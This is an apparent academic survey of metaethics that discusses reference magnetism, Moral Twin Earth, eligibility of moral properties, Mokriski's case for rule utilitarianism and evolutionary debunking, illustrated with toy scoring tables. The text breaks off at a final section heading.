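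The example needs a whole society, though. *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk* (Dunaway 2016) holds that a community's usage helps to fix what its words refer to, because each speaker is disposed to defer to the others. A single egoist who grew up among us and still defers to us about what "wrong" means is therefore talking about wrongness, and is mistaken about it. The question of what else she might mean could arise only if she stopped deferring to us or moved to a town full of people like her.

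### Can rightness be made more elite than its rivals?

The obvious answer is to deny that the rival properties are equally privileged, which amounts to defending the uniqueness assumption. This is easy to do for some rivals. Williams grants that Dunaway and McPherson needn't accept that conventional morality has a basic role in a serious science. The requirements of convention in different countries may have little in common, so conventional morality looks more like fashion than like gold.

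Imprudence is harder to exclude from the privileged properties. Ethics counts as a serious science even though its practitioners disagree about most of its basic principles, so a standard that admits ethics would probably also admit the theory of rational self-interest, whose practitioners agree about rather more.

Dunaway and McPherson also reply on behalf of reductive realists, who identify rightness with a natural property, often a psychological one. They hold that if such a reduction is correct, the property it picks out is far more elite than its psychological rivals. Dunaway's paper on risk helps to explain how. On Peter Railton's theory, as Dunaway summarises it, what ought to be done is what a person would want after experiencing various outcomes, adjusting her desires in response, and considering her options impartially. On Sharon Street's constructivism, a person's obligations are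 those she would believe she had if she were fully coherent and informed, so two people in nearly identical situations could have different obligations merely because they began with different beliefs. Dunaway treats obligation on Street's view as gerrymandered, but thinks it could be highly fundamental on Railton's if the desires that survive the process are common to a wide range of people.

This shows that a property can involve desires and still be elite, but not that Railton's property is more elite than the egoists'. If we replace "impartially" with "from her own point of view" in the description of Railton's theory, we get what a well-informed person would want for herself. This definition is no longer than the original, and people's informed desires for their own health and security are about as widely shared as any. Arguing that the impartial version is more elite because it is the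 correct account of rightness assumes that rightness is more elite than prudence, which is the point at issue.

Non-naturalists, who think that normative properties are of their own kind, causally inert and outside the subject matter of the sciences, may be better placed. Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, argues that magnetism is as available to them as to naturalists, who can't explain reference by causes alone. A chain of other events, such as light reaching an eye or a signal passing along a nerve, always connects an act's being good to somebody's calling it "good". If we pick one event from the chain on each occasion and join them all with "or", we get a disjunctive property that is causally connected to the word every time, just as goodness is. Nothing causal seems to favour goodness over this property. Suikkanen thinks naturalists do best to say that goodness is more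 elite, and since this answer isn't causal, non-naturalists can give it too.

Non-naturalists also have a reason to think that their properties are elite. They hold that goodness is simple, meaning that it can't be analysed in terms of anything more basic, and Suikkanen takes this to make it perfectly elite. He uses this to solve a problem that only non-naturalists have. Suppose we describe every possible good thing in complete natural detail and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting natural property belongs to exactly the good things, so it fits the use of "good" as well as goodness does. Eligibility only has to break this tie, and the word refers to goodness because goodness is far more elite than the enormous disjunction.

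Non-naturalism only partly helps against the egoists. If wrongness is simple and imprudence is a complicated natural property that economists find useful, wrongness is again more elite, although Suikkanen admits that non-naturalists still have to explain how to compare the two. But what is bad for a person also seems to be a normative matter, so a non-naturalist about wrongness will find it hard to explain why prudential badness isn't also a simple property of its own kind. If it is, the two properties are equally elite.

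Suikkanen concedes that magnetism can't favor one non-natural property over another, because presumably they are all equally elite. To explain why "good" refers to goodness and not to, say, rightness, he relies on a network of platitudes that connect normative words, such as "The best option is the right option" and "Rights impose duties". Each word's referent has to stand in the relations that the network describes. This works only if the network is asymmetric, so that no two words occupy matching positions in it. Michael Smith doubted that the platitudes contain enough to ensure this, but James Lenman was more optimistic.

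Even an asymmetric network may not make the egoists' terms refer to what ours do, because they could have a complete network of their own. They can accept that the best option is the right one, if "best" means best for the person choosing. "Rights impose duties" fits badly with egoism, since other people's rights often conflict with one's own interests. If the egoists accept it anyway, that is some reason to think they are talking about wrongness. But they might have dropped it, and then their network fits prudence rather well.

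### Accepting that there are several magnets

In the book chapter *Magnetism and Practical Terms*, Dunaway instead allows for morally relevant magnets besides rightness. He uses magnetism to explain both how stable moral words are and where that stability ends, so a society whose word refers to another magnet isn't a counterexample.

Dunaway's 2016 paper gives examples of such societies. In the simplest, one community uses its "ought" only for the acts that are best all things considered, while another uses its "ought" only for the best of the acts that people can feasibly perform. Dunaway finds it natural to say that both communities speak accurately about different properties and don't disagree. Each word is still fairly stable, because a community that departs slightly from perfect usage still refers to the same property.

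The toy theory shows how both things can be true. Suppose that the two properties, "best" and "best feasible", each have an eliteness of 0.9, that a third, messier property fits each community's actual judgements almost perfectly but has an eliteness of only 0.3, and that the weight is 0.5. With invented fits, the totals are:

| Community | Best | Best feasible | Messy local property | Its "ought" refers to |
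|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.30 | 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 | 0.97 + 0.15 = 1.12 | best |
| Lenient | 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 | 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.30 | 0.97 + 0.15 = 1.12 | best feasible |

In both communities eligibility overrides usage, since moral terms don't refer to the messy property even though it fits usage best. But the two elite properties are equally eligible, so usage decides which of them the terms refer to. If a society gradually became more lenient, its moral terms would switch from one to the other at the point where both fitted equally well.

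Words differ in how many reference magnets lie near their use. Dunaway gives "salad" as an example of a word with none, which behaves like "red". "Gold" has one, and if Dunaway is right, "ought" has at least two.

His verdict about the two communities seems plausible partly because English speakers use "ought" in both ways. We can say that a surgeon ought to have operated at once, but also that, given how tired she was, she ought to have handed over to a colleague, as she did. Dunaway notes that the word can express either notion, depending on context, and the book chapter says that his view can be combined with a contextualist semantics, on which such variation is normal. But if the demanding community blames the surgeon and the lenient one doesn't, they seem to disagree about more than a word. If both would excuse her, and differ only in whether they say "She ought to have, but couldn't"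 or "She did as she ought", it is easier to agree that nothing is in dispute.

In another of Dunaway's examples, a community starts to use "ought" only for obligatory acts that a typical person could perform without much emotional distress, and without coercion or bribery. Dunaway says the community's word then refers to a new property, which he calls obligation*. He also says beliefs about obligation* are still normative, because they remain connected to motivation, praise and blame. So he accepts that two words can have the same practical role and different referents.

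It isn't clear, however, that Dunaway's theory supports this example. Obligation* is obligation plus a restriction, like the code of the people who think it fine to mislead tourists. If it is less elite than obligation, a small difference in usage might not be enough to change what the word refers to. For obligation* to be a rival magnet, the property of being both obligatory and easy to bear must itself be privileged, and Dunaway introduces it only as an illustration.

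The concession may also weaken magnetism more than it first appears to, because the egoists differ from us in the same kind of way as the people on Moral Twin Earth. If economists' interest in self-interest can make imprudence elite, their interest in total welfare might also make producing the most happiness elite. Suppose that rightness is passing the universal-law test. Then "good" on Earth, where people apply the word to whatever produces the most happiness, may refer to producing the most happiness, and Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would be talking past each other. A magnetist can allow that some possible societies use moral words to talk about something else, but magnetism appealed to realists because it was supposed to show that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings were talking about the same thing.

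### Letting practical role fix reference

Everyone in these examples blames people for doing what they call "wrong". Several philosophers have proposed that a moral word's role in blame, rather than eliteness, fixes its referent.

Ralph Wedgwood's version starts from the rules that someone has to follow to understand a word. For "better than", the rule is roughly that accepting "X is better than Y" commits you to preferring X to Y. The word refers to whatever relation makes that preference correct exactly when the belief is true. Suikkanen objects that this doesn't settle whether the word refers to a non-natural relation or to a natural one that necessarily holds in the same cases. The objection matters to non-naturalists, but it does little to weaken the explanation of disagreement, because two societies that follow the same rule will be ranking the same options by the same standard whichever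 relation the word refers to.

Williams, who says in his 2018 paper that thinkers should be interpreted so as to make them as reasonable as possible, gives the most detailed argument. It concerns thoughts in the first instance, and it goes roughly like this for an imaginary person called Sally, who has a concept, W:

1. When Sally judges that somebody's act was W, this makes her blame that person, unless she thinks there was an excuse. When she judges that it wasn't W, this keeps her from blaming them.
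2. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one on which she responds best to reasons, and in her case this is the one that makes the most sense of how W is linked to blame.
3. If Harry cheated in an exam, it makes sense to blame him directly on judging that his cheating was wrong. It doesn't make sense to blame him directly for a feature that can be present without wrongness, such as failing to produce the most happiness.
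4. If Harry voted tactically, it makes sense to refrain from blaming him on judging that his vote wasn't wrong. Refraining merely because it wasn't, say, a selfish deception would make no sense, since it might have been wrong for another reason.
5. So W refers to wrongness.

Williams assumes for the sake of the example that being wrong is violating the categorical imperative, but the argument has the same form on other views of wrongness. Sally might be a utilitarian, who thinks that only the amount of happiness matters. She would then blame Harry because his cheating reduced happiness, but only because she believes that reducing happiness is wrong. On Williams's assumption, that belief is mistaken, though it may still be reasonable.

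The argument applies directly to the egoists. If their word "wrong" means imprudent, they have true beliefs about which acts are "wrong", but they habitually blame people for something that doesn't merit blame. If it means wrong, they have a false moral theory but react sensibly to what they believe. Williams's interpreter prefers to read them as mistaken, provided they came by the theory reasonably. This preference doesn't depend on how elite imprudence is.

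An egoist philosopher could make the same argument from different moral premises. If she believes that only imprudence merits blame, she will conclude that the word "wrong" refers to imprudence in her society and in ours, and that we are the ones misapplying it. She and Williams agree that the word refers to the same property in both societies, but disagree about which property it is. If there is a fact about what merits blame, their disagreement has a correct answer.

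A further attraction of Williams's account is that it needs no special rule for moral words, since he explains in the same way why "green" doesn't mean grue. Someone who has examined five hundred emeralds and found them all green has a reason to believe that all emeralds are green but, on the theory of evidence Williams assumes, no reason to believe that they are all grue. So we interpret her as more reasonable if we take "green" to mean green rather than grue. On this account, natural properties are magnets only for words that people use to generalise from experience. People do generalise about wrongness, but they could generalise equally well about imprudence, so the link between "wrong" and blame, rather than the word's use in generalising, determines that it refers to wrongness.

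### Where the role stops deciding

Williams allows that some concepts linked to blame don't determinately refer to wrongness. His example is Suzy, who has the same disposition to blame as Sally, but also a basic, unshakeable disposition to judge an act W as soon as she judges that it fails to produce the most happiness. Unlike Sally, she didn't reach this by thinking about cases or arguing with her friends. Interpreting W as wrongness makes her way of forming judgements unreasonable, while interpreting it as failing to produce the most happiness makes her way of blaming unreasonable. Williams sees no principled ground for ranking one interpretation above the other, so he concludes that the reference of Suzy's concept is indeterminate.

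So the verdict on the egoists depends on facts about them that the story leaves out. If they are egoists by conviction, and could in principle be argued out of it, they are like Sally. If they each move from "That did her no good" to "That was wrong" without thinking the step could need support, they are like Suzy. A referee pointed out to Williams that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth may not be sensitive to this distinction. That seems a serious difficulty, because most people hearing such stories form a view about whether the two sides disagree without asking how anyone acquired their principles.

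Depraved codes raise a related problem. Williams imagines Sarpek, a Klingon who lives by a code of personal honour and blames Theresa for an act of kindness. If his upbringing and misleading experience make his moral beliefs reasonable, his case is like Sally's. If such beliefs are unreasonable however he came by them, another reading of his concept may make his beliefs more reasonable and his blaming less so, which would make his case like Suzy's. Williams leaves open which description is correct. Interpreters would disagree about the inverted society in the same way.

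Williams also assumes that moral reasons apply to people whatever their aims. Railton and Boyd think these reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. Williams says that if they are right, his argument would secure a common referent only among people who share the relevant aim. The egoists might well lack it.

### Same role, same referent?

Matti Eklund has argued that ardent realists, who hold that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting, are committed to a simpler and stronger principle, Referential Normativity. As Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) state it in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, two predicates conventionally associated with the same normative role thereby have the same reference. Suppose that two societies each have a word that settles what to do, and that the words refer to different properties. An ardent realist will want to ask which society's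 word refers to the property that reality favours. But if we ask which acts are "really right", the answer is guaranteed to favour us, because we are using our own word, and the other society's answer is guaranteed to favour them for the same reason. The realist seems unable to put the question into words. If Referential Normativity is true, this situation can't arise, because words with the same role refer to the same property. Eklund remains neutral about whether the principle is true.

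If a moral word's role determines what it refers to, the amount of divergence in usage no longer matters. Schroeter and Schroeter say that humans and intelligent spiders could contradict each other about what is right, so long as both had a word with the required role. But they argue that the role is too thin to determine the reference. It consists of connections with motives, emotions and decisions, from which the theory has to derive a single property with exact conditions for which acts are right, for which people, in every possible situation. It isn't even obvious from the role that the word refers to a property, since a word that merely expressed approval might guide action in the same way.

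They add that an interpretation has to help explain how people think. Taking Theresa May's word "Brexit" to refer to the number three, for example, would not help explain anything she did as prime minister. An interpretation should therefore reflect, at least in part, what speakers apply their words to and what they infer from them. Taking the egoists' word to refer to wrongness explains whom they resent, given what they judge, but it explains the judgements themselves only by attributing a false theory to them.

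Williams's account of the role includes more than Eklund's bare principle, because it adds facts about what merits blame. This answers the complaint about thinness if exactly one property merits blame. If two did, or if it were indeterminate which one does, a new version of the egoists' problem would arise.

Not every ardent realist accepts Eklund's argument. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that tying reference to role does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund's challenge without that tie. One would expect a defender of magnetism to take this view, since magnetism has to allow that two societies could decide, blame and regret in the same way and still refer to different things.

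The two approaches give different verdicts about particular societies:

| Society | If eligibility and fit decide | If practical role decides |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a local code that isn't elite, and blames people who break it | wrongness, unless the misfit is too great | wrongness |
| Egoists by conviction, who blame the imprudent | imprudence, if it is as elite as wrongness | wrongness |
| Condemns acts caused by a drug that pharmacologists study | the property of being caused by that drug | wrongness, if people came by the view reasonably |
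| Lists nearly all and only the wrong acts, and blames nobody | wrongness | no verdict |

To explain the last row, imagine a people who think blame is childish, but whose annalists have a word that they apply to murders, betrayals and frauds, and to hardly anything that isn't wrong. The magnetist can easily explain why this word refers to wrongness, because wrongness fits its usage well and is elite. Williams's thesis is that a concept refers to wrongness if it is linked to blame in the right way. This doesn't imply that a word without the link refers to something else. The annalists' word might refer to wrongness for some other reason, such as its use in generalising about what people do.

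The two approaches also treat error differently. On the toy theory, enough wrong applications will make the word refer to another property. On Williams's view, a wrong application doesn't count against someone's referring to wrongness if they had a reasonable route to it. A society could therefore be mistaken about most of its cases and still be talking about wrongness, while Suzy might agree with us about many acts without determinately talking about wrongness.

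## Could our own moral usage be the one that is overridden?

So far, the examples of misapplied moral words have all come from other societies. But the toy theory scores properties for fit and eliteness in the same way for every society. If a pull of 0.30 can leave people on Moral Twin Earth wrong about a third of the acts they judge, it can do the same to us.

If our own usage were overridden, many of the acts we call right wouldn't be right. Our word "right" would still refer to rightness, because in English it refers to rightness, whatever rightness turns out to be. Simultaneity is a precedent for such widespread error, since everyone was wrong about it before special relativity.

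Measuring eliteness in our own language would favour us, but a Twin Earthling could do the same in theirs. We have only the protection that every society has, which on the earlier limits from "gold" and "jade" means being right at least 47% of the time. Whether we are badly wrong depends on which property is elite.

### Simplicity as evidence in ethics

In 2020 the philosopher David Mokriski published two papers on what magnetism would imply for moral theory. One of them argues that ethical naturalists can't use it to answer Moral Twin Earth without accepting that a kind of simplicity is a guide to moral truth. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

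1. "Right" refers to the property with the best balance of fit and eligibility.
2. A theory of what makes acts right is therefore true only if it picks out that property.
3. A property is more elite the less gerrymandered its definition is, which means that the definition is shorter, less complex and less of a miscellany.
4. So if two moral theories fit our judgements equally well, the one with the simpler property is more likely to be true. A simpler theory can also be true although it fits our judgements less well.

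Philosophers of science have long puzzled over why simplicity should be a sign of truth. Magnetism would explain this in ethics, because a property's simplicity would help to make it the one we are talking about. This would favour theories with a single basic principle, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right acts conform to principles people could reasonably agree on), over theories with many independent principles or none. Mokriski's dissertation, *On the Appeal to Naturalness in Metaphilosophy*, extends the point to the rest of philosophy, and concedes that the disfavoured theories are often very plausible and deserve the label "common sense".

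### The case for rule utilitarianism

Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, compares three theories of which acts are permissible. Under act utilitarianism, an act is permissible if no available alternative would produce more well-being. Under the pluralism of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, we have many separate duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and have to judge which is weightier when they conflict. Under rule utilitarianism, an act is permissible if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the greatest expected value for everyone's well-being.

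All three can start from the vague idea that we have some moral reason to promote the good. Mokriski then asks five questions that any such theory has to answer.

| Question | Act utilitarianism | Ross's pluralism | Rule utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are some acts wrong even if they do the most good? | No | Yes | Yes, because trust depends on people accepting rules against lying and stealing |
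| Is there a limit to how much good we must do? | No | Yes | Yes, because a very demanding rule would be costly to teach and people would keep breaking it |
| Is anything besides well-being worth pursuing for its own sake? | No | Yes | Yes, because people who aim only at well-being tend to produce less of it |
| May we favour family and friends? | No | Yes | Yes, because close relationships need partiality |
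| Does it matter who gets the benefits? | No | Yes | Yes, because goods help the worse off more, and rewards encourage people to contribute |

Most people answer yes to all five, so act utilitarianism fits our judgements badly. Ross's theory fits them very well, but each yes makes its definition of permissibility longer. The definition has to list the forbidden kinds of act and the exceptions to each. It also has to specify how much good is enough, how to weigh knowledge against virtue and well-being, how much priority to give oneself, one's family and one's friends, and how much extra weight to give the deserving and the badly off. Countless other properties differ from the one it defines only by a small adjustment to a weight, and singling out any of them would be arbitrary.

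Rule utilitarianism gives the same five answers and can be defined in one sentence. Its rules are complicated because of facts about what people are like and what happens when they accept a rule, but the definition doesn't have to mention those facts. Similarly, a short law of gravity gives the planets complicated orbits.

Here is how the comparison might look in the toy theory, with invented numbers and a weight of 0.5:

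| Theory | Fit | Eliteness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ross's pluralism | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rule utilitarianism | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Rule utilitarianism scores highest, so 15% of our own moral judgements would be false. It outscores Ross's theory at any weight on naturalness above 0.2, and act utilitarianism at any weight below 1.5. But if its fit with our usage were 0.70, it would need a weight above 0.5 to outscore Ross's theory, and the case of "red" might not allow a weight that high.

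How well the theory fits our usage therefore matters, and Mokriski considers several reasons to think it fits worse than it seems. One is that it may get the exceptions to moral rules wrong. We might feel that sparing a stranger an awkward hour is no excuse for breaking a promise, but the best rule might count it as one. He replies that the theory fits far better than act utilitarianism just by having rules and exceptions, that we are fairly open to revising exactly what the exceptions are, and that eligibility can make up for any remaining misfit.

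Another is that in a world where people had very different minds, the best rules might permit torture. He replies that judgements about far-fetched cases count for less in fixing reference than judgements about familiar ones. That seems reasonable. It also doesn't rescue act utilitarianism, because its most implausible demands, such as treating one's own children like strangers, come up every day.

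The objection about reasons seems harder to answer. Most of us think breaking a promise is wrong in itself, not because the best rules prohibit it. Mokriski points out that people also expect some deeper explanation to unify morality, and that philosophers complained about Ross's "unconnected heap" of duties long before anyone discussed eligibility. Both views presumably count towards fit, but it isn't obvious that they are equally strong. I doubt many people would give up the belief that cruelty is wrong in itself for a unified theory.

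### What the argument assumes

Mokriski doesn't claim that rule utilitarianism beats every other theory. Someone who starts from respect for persons might reach contractualism by similar reasoning. He also concedes that a community of committed act utilitarians may refer to the act-utilitarian property. If that property fit their use at 0.95 and the rule-utilitarian one at 0.60, the totals at a weight of 0.5 would be 1.35 and 0.90. So on his view magnetism secures a shared referent only for communities whose moral usage is close to common sense. He suggests, though, that the act-utilitarian property might be ruled out if it can't guide action as permissibility does.

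The argument doesn't apply to non-naturalists. For them, rightness is perfectly elite whichever acts have it, so the simplicity of a moral theory is no evidence about which acts are right.

Naturalists could resist by questioning how Mokriski judges eliteness. Since nobody knows how to define permissibility in fundamental terms, he uses the complexity of a definition in ordinary English as a guide. "Green or circular" is more complex than "green", so its full definition is presumably more complex too. But some short English words may have very complex full definitions. A full definition of rule utilitarianism has to specify what it is for a population to accept a moral code, including details such as how many people must accept it. Mokriski admits that these details might make the theory somewhat less eligible, though he expects it to remain far more eligible than Ross's.

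I think a more serious difficulty is Mokriski's explicit assumption that rightness isn't a response-dependent property, such as being permitted by the moral framework that an idealised person would endorse. That property also has a short definition, and it could fit our judgements about as well as Ross's theory does, because an idealised version of us might endorse Ross's duties. With a fit of 0.95 and an eliteness of 0.50, it would score 1.20 and beat rule utilitarianism. He agrees that this is the most promising way to keep Ross's verdicts. A realist may dislike it because it makes rightness depend on minds, but eligibility alone gives no reason to rule it out. If it scored highest, simplicity would support much of common-sense morality instead of overriding it.

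### The parallel with knowledge

Outside ethics, philosophers had already used eligibility to defend a simple theory against common judgements. Suppose you look into a field, see a dog that looks like a sheep, and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind a hill. Your belief is true and you have good evidence for it, but most philosophers would say you don't know it. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, most epistemologists have given up the simple theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

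Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that they gave it up too quickly. He judges a theory by four standards:

- It should conflict with few intuitions, and preferably weak ones or ones we can explain away.
- It shouldn't have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It should analyse a theoretically significant concept in significant terms.
- It should be simple.

The justified-true-belief theory fits our intuitions badly but may do better than its rivals on the other standards. Weatherson thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that we should keep the theory and reject the intuitions that conflict with it. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines his defence and adds a new one, but still concludes that knowledge isn't justified true belief.

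Weatherson contrasts this with ethics, where people rarely treat a counterexample to utilitarianism as immediately fatal. They have reason to be cautious, because moral intuitions have been badly wrong before. He notes that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. But he holds that a theory that disagrees with nearly all our intuitions is false for that reason.

Weatherson's remarks on whales suggest another way to understand an apparent override of our own moral usage. People once called whales fish, and we now say that they were wrong. Weatherson thinks this reflects a constraint on what words mean, but he allows that we might instead be reforming our language as science advances. A moral theory that departs from common judgement raises the same question. Rule utilitarians might have discovered what "permissible" meant all along, or they might be recommending a neater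 meaning for it. If they are only recommending a new meaning, our old judgements were true in the old sense, and magnetism hasn't overridden anything.

### Should metaphysics decide what to do?

Suppose a doctor has promised to tell a patient the test results, and now wonders whether to hold back bad news. A philosopher tells her that the property that permits her to keep quiet has a shorter definition than the property that doesn't. This seems a poor reason to break a promise. Many philosophers hold that ethics is autonomous, meaning roughly that we can't settle moral questions from outside ethics, and magnetism appears to violate that autonomy.

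Clarke-Doane cites an example of Matti Eklund's that illustrates the worry. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more elite property, because all the foods its members like contain a certain chemical element. It would be silly to conclude that this community has better taste.

The magnetist can reply that eliteness was never meant to be the doctor's reason for keeping quiet. If rule utilitarianism is true, her reason is that the rules that would do people the most good permit her to. Eliteness is only evidence that permissibility consists in being permitted by those rules. This reply helps, but the evidence still comes from outside ethics.

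Dunaway and McPherson have a more direct reply. They count ethics among the serious sciences, so they can say that we find out which moral property is elite by doing ethics, that is, by comparing cases and looking for the principles that best explain them. Metaphysics explains why our word refers to that property, and ethicists try to describe it.

This protects the autonomy of ethics but makes magnetism much less useful as a method. Mokriski objects that if degrees of eliteness don't depend on definitions, different theorists will tend to find their own preferred properties the most elite. A follower of Ross can say that the balance of duties is basic in ethics, and a utilitarian can say the same of well-being. Eliteness then can't help us choose between them. Our everyday judgements may still be wrong on this view, but it would take a moral argument to show it. I think this is the more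 believable position.

Even a magnetist who leaves the method of ethics unchanged may not be morally neutral. In *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, Väyrynen (2018) considers whether aborting a 24-week-old fetus is permissible. Suppose that two properties fit our use of "permissible" equally well, that such abortions have one and lack the other, and that the one they have is more elite. According to magnetism, "permissible" then refers to the more elite property, so "Such abortions are permissible" is true. Väyrynen argues that this makes eliteness morally relevant, because it affects which answers to the question of what to do are true. But the claim that something is morally relevant is a moral claim, so the theory of reference has a moral commitment built into it.

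A critic will say that this confuses words with what they refer to. A claim about the word "tiger" isn't a claim about tigers. If "permissible" had referred to the other property, people would have spoken differently, but the same abortions would still have been permissible.

Väyrynen replies that moral words are special because we use them to decide what to do. Suppose someone learns that eliteness ties "right" to a standard that blurs important moral distinctions. She might admit that "This act is right" is a true sentence of English but refuse to be guided by it. If so, anyone who does let the word guide them is assuming that the standard deserves to guide them. It seems to me that this moral assumption lies more in how we use the theory's results than in the theory itself. In any case, Väyrynen doesn't think such commitments discredit a theory.

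### Are we lucky to have the right morality?

Evolution also gives us a reason to think our own moral judgements could be wrong. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Sharon Street, who gave the best-known version, points out that creatures could have had many other beliefs, such as that infanticide is admirable or that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If there are moral facts independent of all these attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence that we ended up with the true beliefs.

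Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, argues that debunkers who reason this way assume, though they seldom say so, that our possible counterparts would disagree with us. If *n* groups all contradict one another and no group has any special reason to trust itself, each has at best a 1-in-*n* chance of being correct. But if the admirers of infanticide express a different concept by "good", their beliefs are consistent with ours, and every group could be right.

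Dogramaci favours a view on which each moral community has its own concepts, which correctly apply to the things its members typically apply them to. The Aztecs had a word for avocados and the ancient Egyptians didn't, but we don't think the Aztecs were lucky to have found the truth about avocados. Similarly, our history gave us our moral concepts and moral beliefs together, so it isn't surprising that they match. Dogramaci accepts that an Aztec who calls it permissible to cut out a victim's heart and an Egyptian who denies this may both be speaking truly, because he has no firm intuition that they disagree.

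The threat from debunking therefore depends on how strong the pull is. If there is no pull, fit with use determines reference, so each group refers to its own property and the debunker loses the premise that the groups disagree about the same one. An enormous pull gives the debunker what the argument needs, since nearly every possible group then refers to rightness and is badly wrong about it. The realist answers Moral Twin Earth by holding that distant communities disagree with us, which also makes those communities our rivals in the lottery over who has true moral beliefs.

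A moderate pull limits how wrong we could be. At the earlier pull of 0.30, the purple-screamers probably drop out of the lottery, unless their word's practical role counts for a great deal. Everyone who remains, including us if we are in it, is right about at least 65% of cases. That may not be very reassuring, because the 65% could be mostly easy cases, such as pulling a child out of a pond, while we are wrong about most of the cases that people argue over.

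Theories that fix reference by practical role, such as Williams's, might allow that the distant groups still refer to wrongness, since people who reasonably came to accept a mistaken moral theory can do so. Dogramaci replies that few people are like that. Someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it fine to eat doesn't consult a theory that permits eating meat, and he thinks most homophobes don't reason from a doctrine either. If such people move directly from a description to a moral verdict, then by Williams's own standard they may not determinately disagree with anyone who moves directly to a different one. Dogramaci's claim about how people reason is empirical, but he supports it with common sense rather than data. His argument also seems too quick about people who change their minds when challenged, since their readiness to do so is presumably part of what they mean.

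Simplicity might offer the realist a partial answer to the debunker. If a property's simplicity is evidence that "right" refers to it, then some of our evidence about rightness doesn't come from our evolved reactions, and we could use it to correct them. But to correct many of those reactions, simplicity would need a lot of weight against use in fixing reference, and the more weight it has, the more of our possible counterparts refer to the same property as we do and disagree with us about which acts have it.

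## Must we share reference with an abhorrent society to disagree with it?

Realists want a strong pull mainly because they think that two people can't disagree about what is right unless their words for "right" refer to the same property. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2002) finds this premise in R. M. Hare's claim that people who mean different things by their words are only talking past one another. Horgan and Timmons use it against Boyd, and magnetists accept it when they try to show that speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth refer to the same property. If the premise is false, a realist could concede that an abhorrent society's word for "right" refers to a different property than ours does and still say that we disagree with that society.

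### Conflict over what to do

A couple can disagree about whether to go on holiday even when what each of them says is true. One says that the trip would cost more than they can afford, and the other says that the children would love it.

Merli thinks the dispute between the two planets could be like this. He combines naturalistic realism about words like "good" with expressivism about what Allan Gibbard calls "the last ought before action". Expressivists hold that a judgement of this kind expresses an attitude, such as a commitment, and doesn't describe a fact. On this view, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets, and both travellers speak truly about killing one person to save five. They still conflict, because the Earthling is for killing the one and the Twin Earthling is against it. David Copp made a similar point in 2000.

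The proposal works only if someone can reach a moral verdict and still have to decide what to do, and Merli gives reasons to think this is possible. When someone follows self-interest instead of morality, we think she is wicked or weak-willed, not that she has misunderstood what prudence requires. So prudence and morality can conflict, and she still has to choose between them. He also notes that "It would be financially crazy to take this trip" can be used to urge someone either to stay at home or to go anyway.

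But conflict over what to do can't explain everything about moral disagreement. Two thieves who want the same painting are in conflict, but neither thinks the other has made a mistake. Gibbard's version does better, because he treats these judgements as plans that also cover what to do in other people's situations. A thief needn't plan to leave the painting alone if she were in her rival's position, whereas the Earthling favours killing the one, whoever has to choose. This makes the conflict look much more like disagreement, though it still doesn't give either side a false belief.

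### Conflicting beliefs behind compatible sentences

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow define a disagreement as two people having incompatible beliefs about some question, and a dispute as a conversation in which people try to express a disagreement. What people say in a dispute can be a poor guide to their underlying disagreement.

The characters, Sonya from Earth and Kano from Outworld, come from a video game. In one example, Kano has told Sonya that their match will start when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says, "The match will begin soon." She replies, "The wind is blowing from the west." Both sentences could be true, but she clearly disagrees with him about when the match will begin.

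Differences in meaning needn't remove a disagreement either. Suppose Kano says it's fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and Sonya later discovers that on Outworld "conscious" means able to speak. They have misunderstood each other, but he still believes it's fine to torture conscious beings that can speak, and she doesn't. If "torture" had meant "play with" on Outworld, they would not have disagreed.

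Elliott and Isserow apply this to analytic naturalism, on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits its role in a community's shared moral theory. They assume the worst case for their view, in which "obligatory" refers to different properties on the two worlds. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, Kano says that it isn't, and both speak truly. The disagreement then arises as follows:

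1. Sonya thinks that what is obligatory, in her sense, is what people have especially weighty reasons to do apart from self-interest. So she believes that people usually have such reasons to give to charity.
2. Kano thinks the same about what is obligatory in his sense. Since giving to charity isn't obligatory in that sense, he believes that people usually have no such reasons to give.
3. Both mean the same thing by "reason", so these beliefs can't both be true.

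This explains why our sense that the two planets disagree depends so much on practical role. If the people of Outworld called an act "obligatory" only when it gave them a good cardiovascular workout, and said that such acts helped them lose fat, nobody would think they disagreed with Sonya about charity.

The argument is convincing about "obligatory", but it relies on the two worlds sharing the concept of a reason. Elliott and Isserow also consider a case in which the worlds differ in all their normative words, including "reason". They argue that if two normative theories have similar links to the rest of the world but apply their words to different acts, the theories will probably contradict each other on non-normative matters.

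It's less clear that this captures the right disagreement. Suppose that people on each world believe that everyone feels guilty about failing to do what they "ought" to do, in that world's sense of "ought". At least one of these beliefs is false. Psychologists could find out which are false, and both sides could accept the result. Sonya would presumably still think that Kano should give to charity, and they would go on arguing even though they no longer disagreed about any non-normative claim.

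### Arguing about which concept to use

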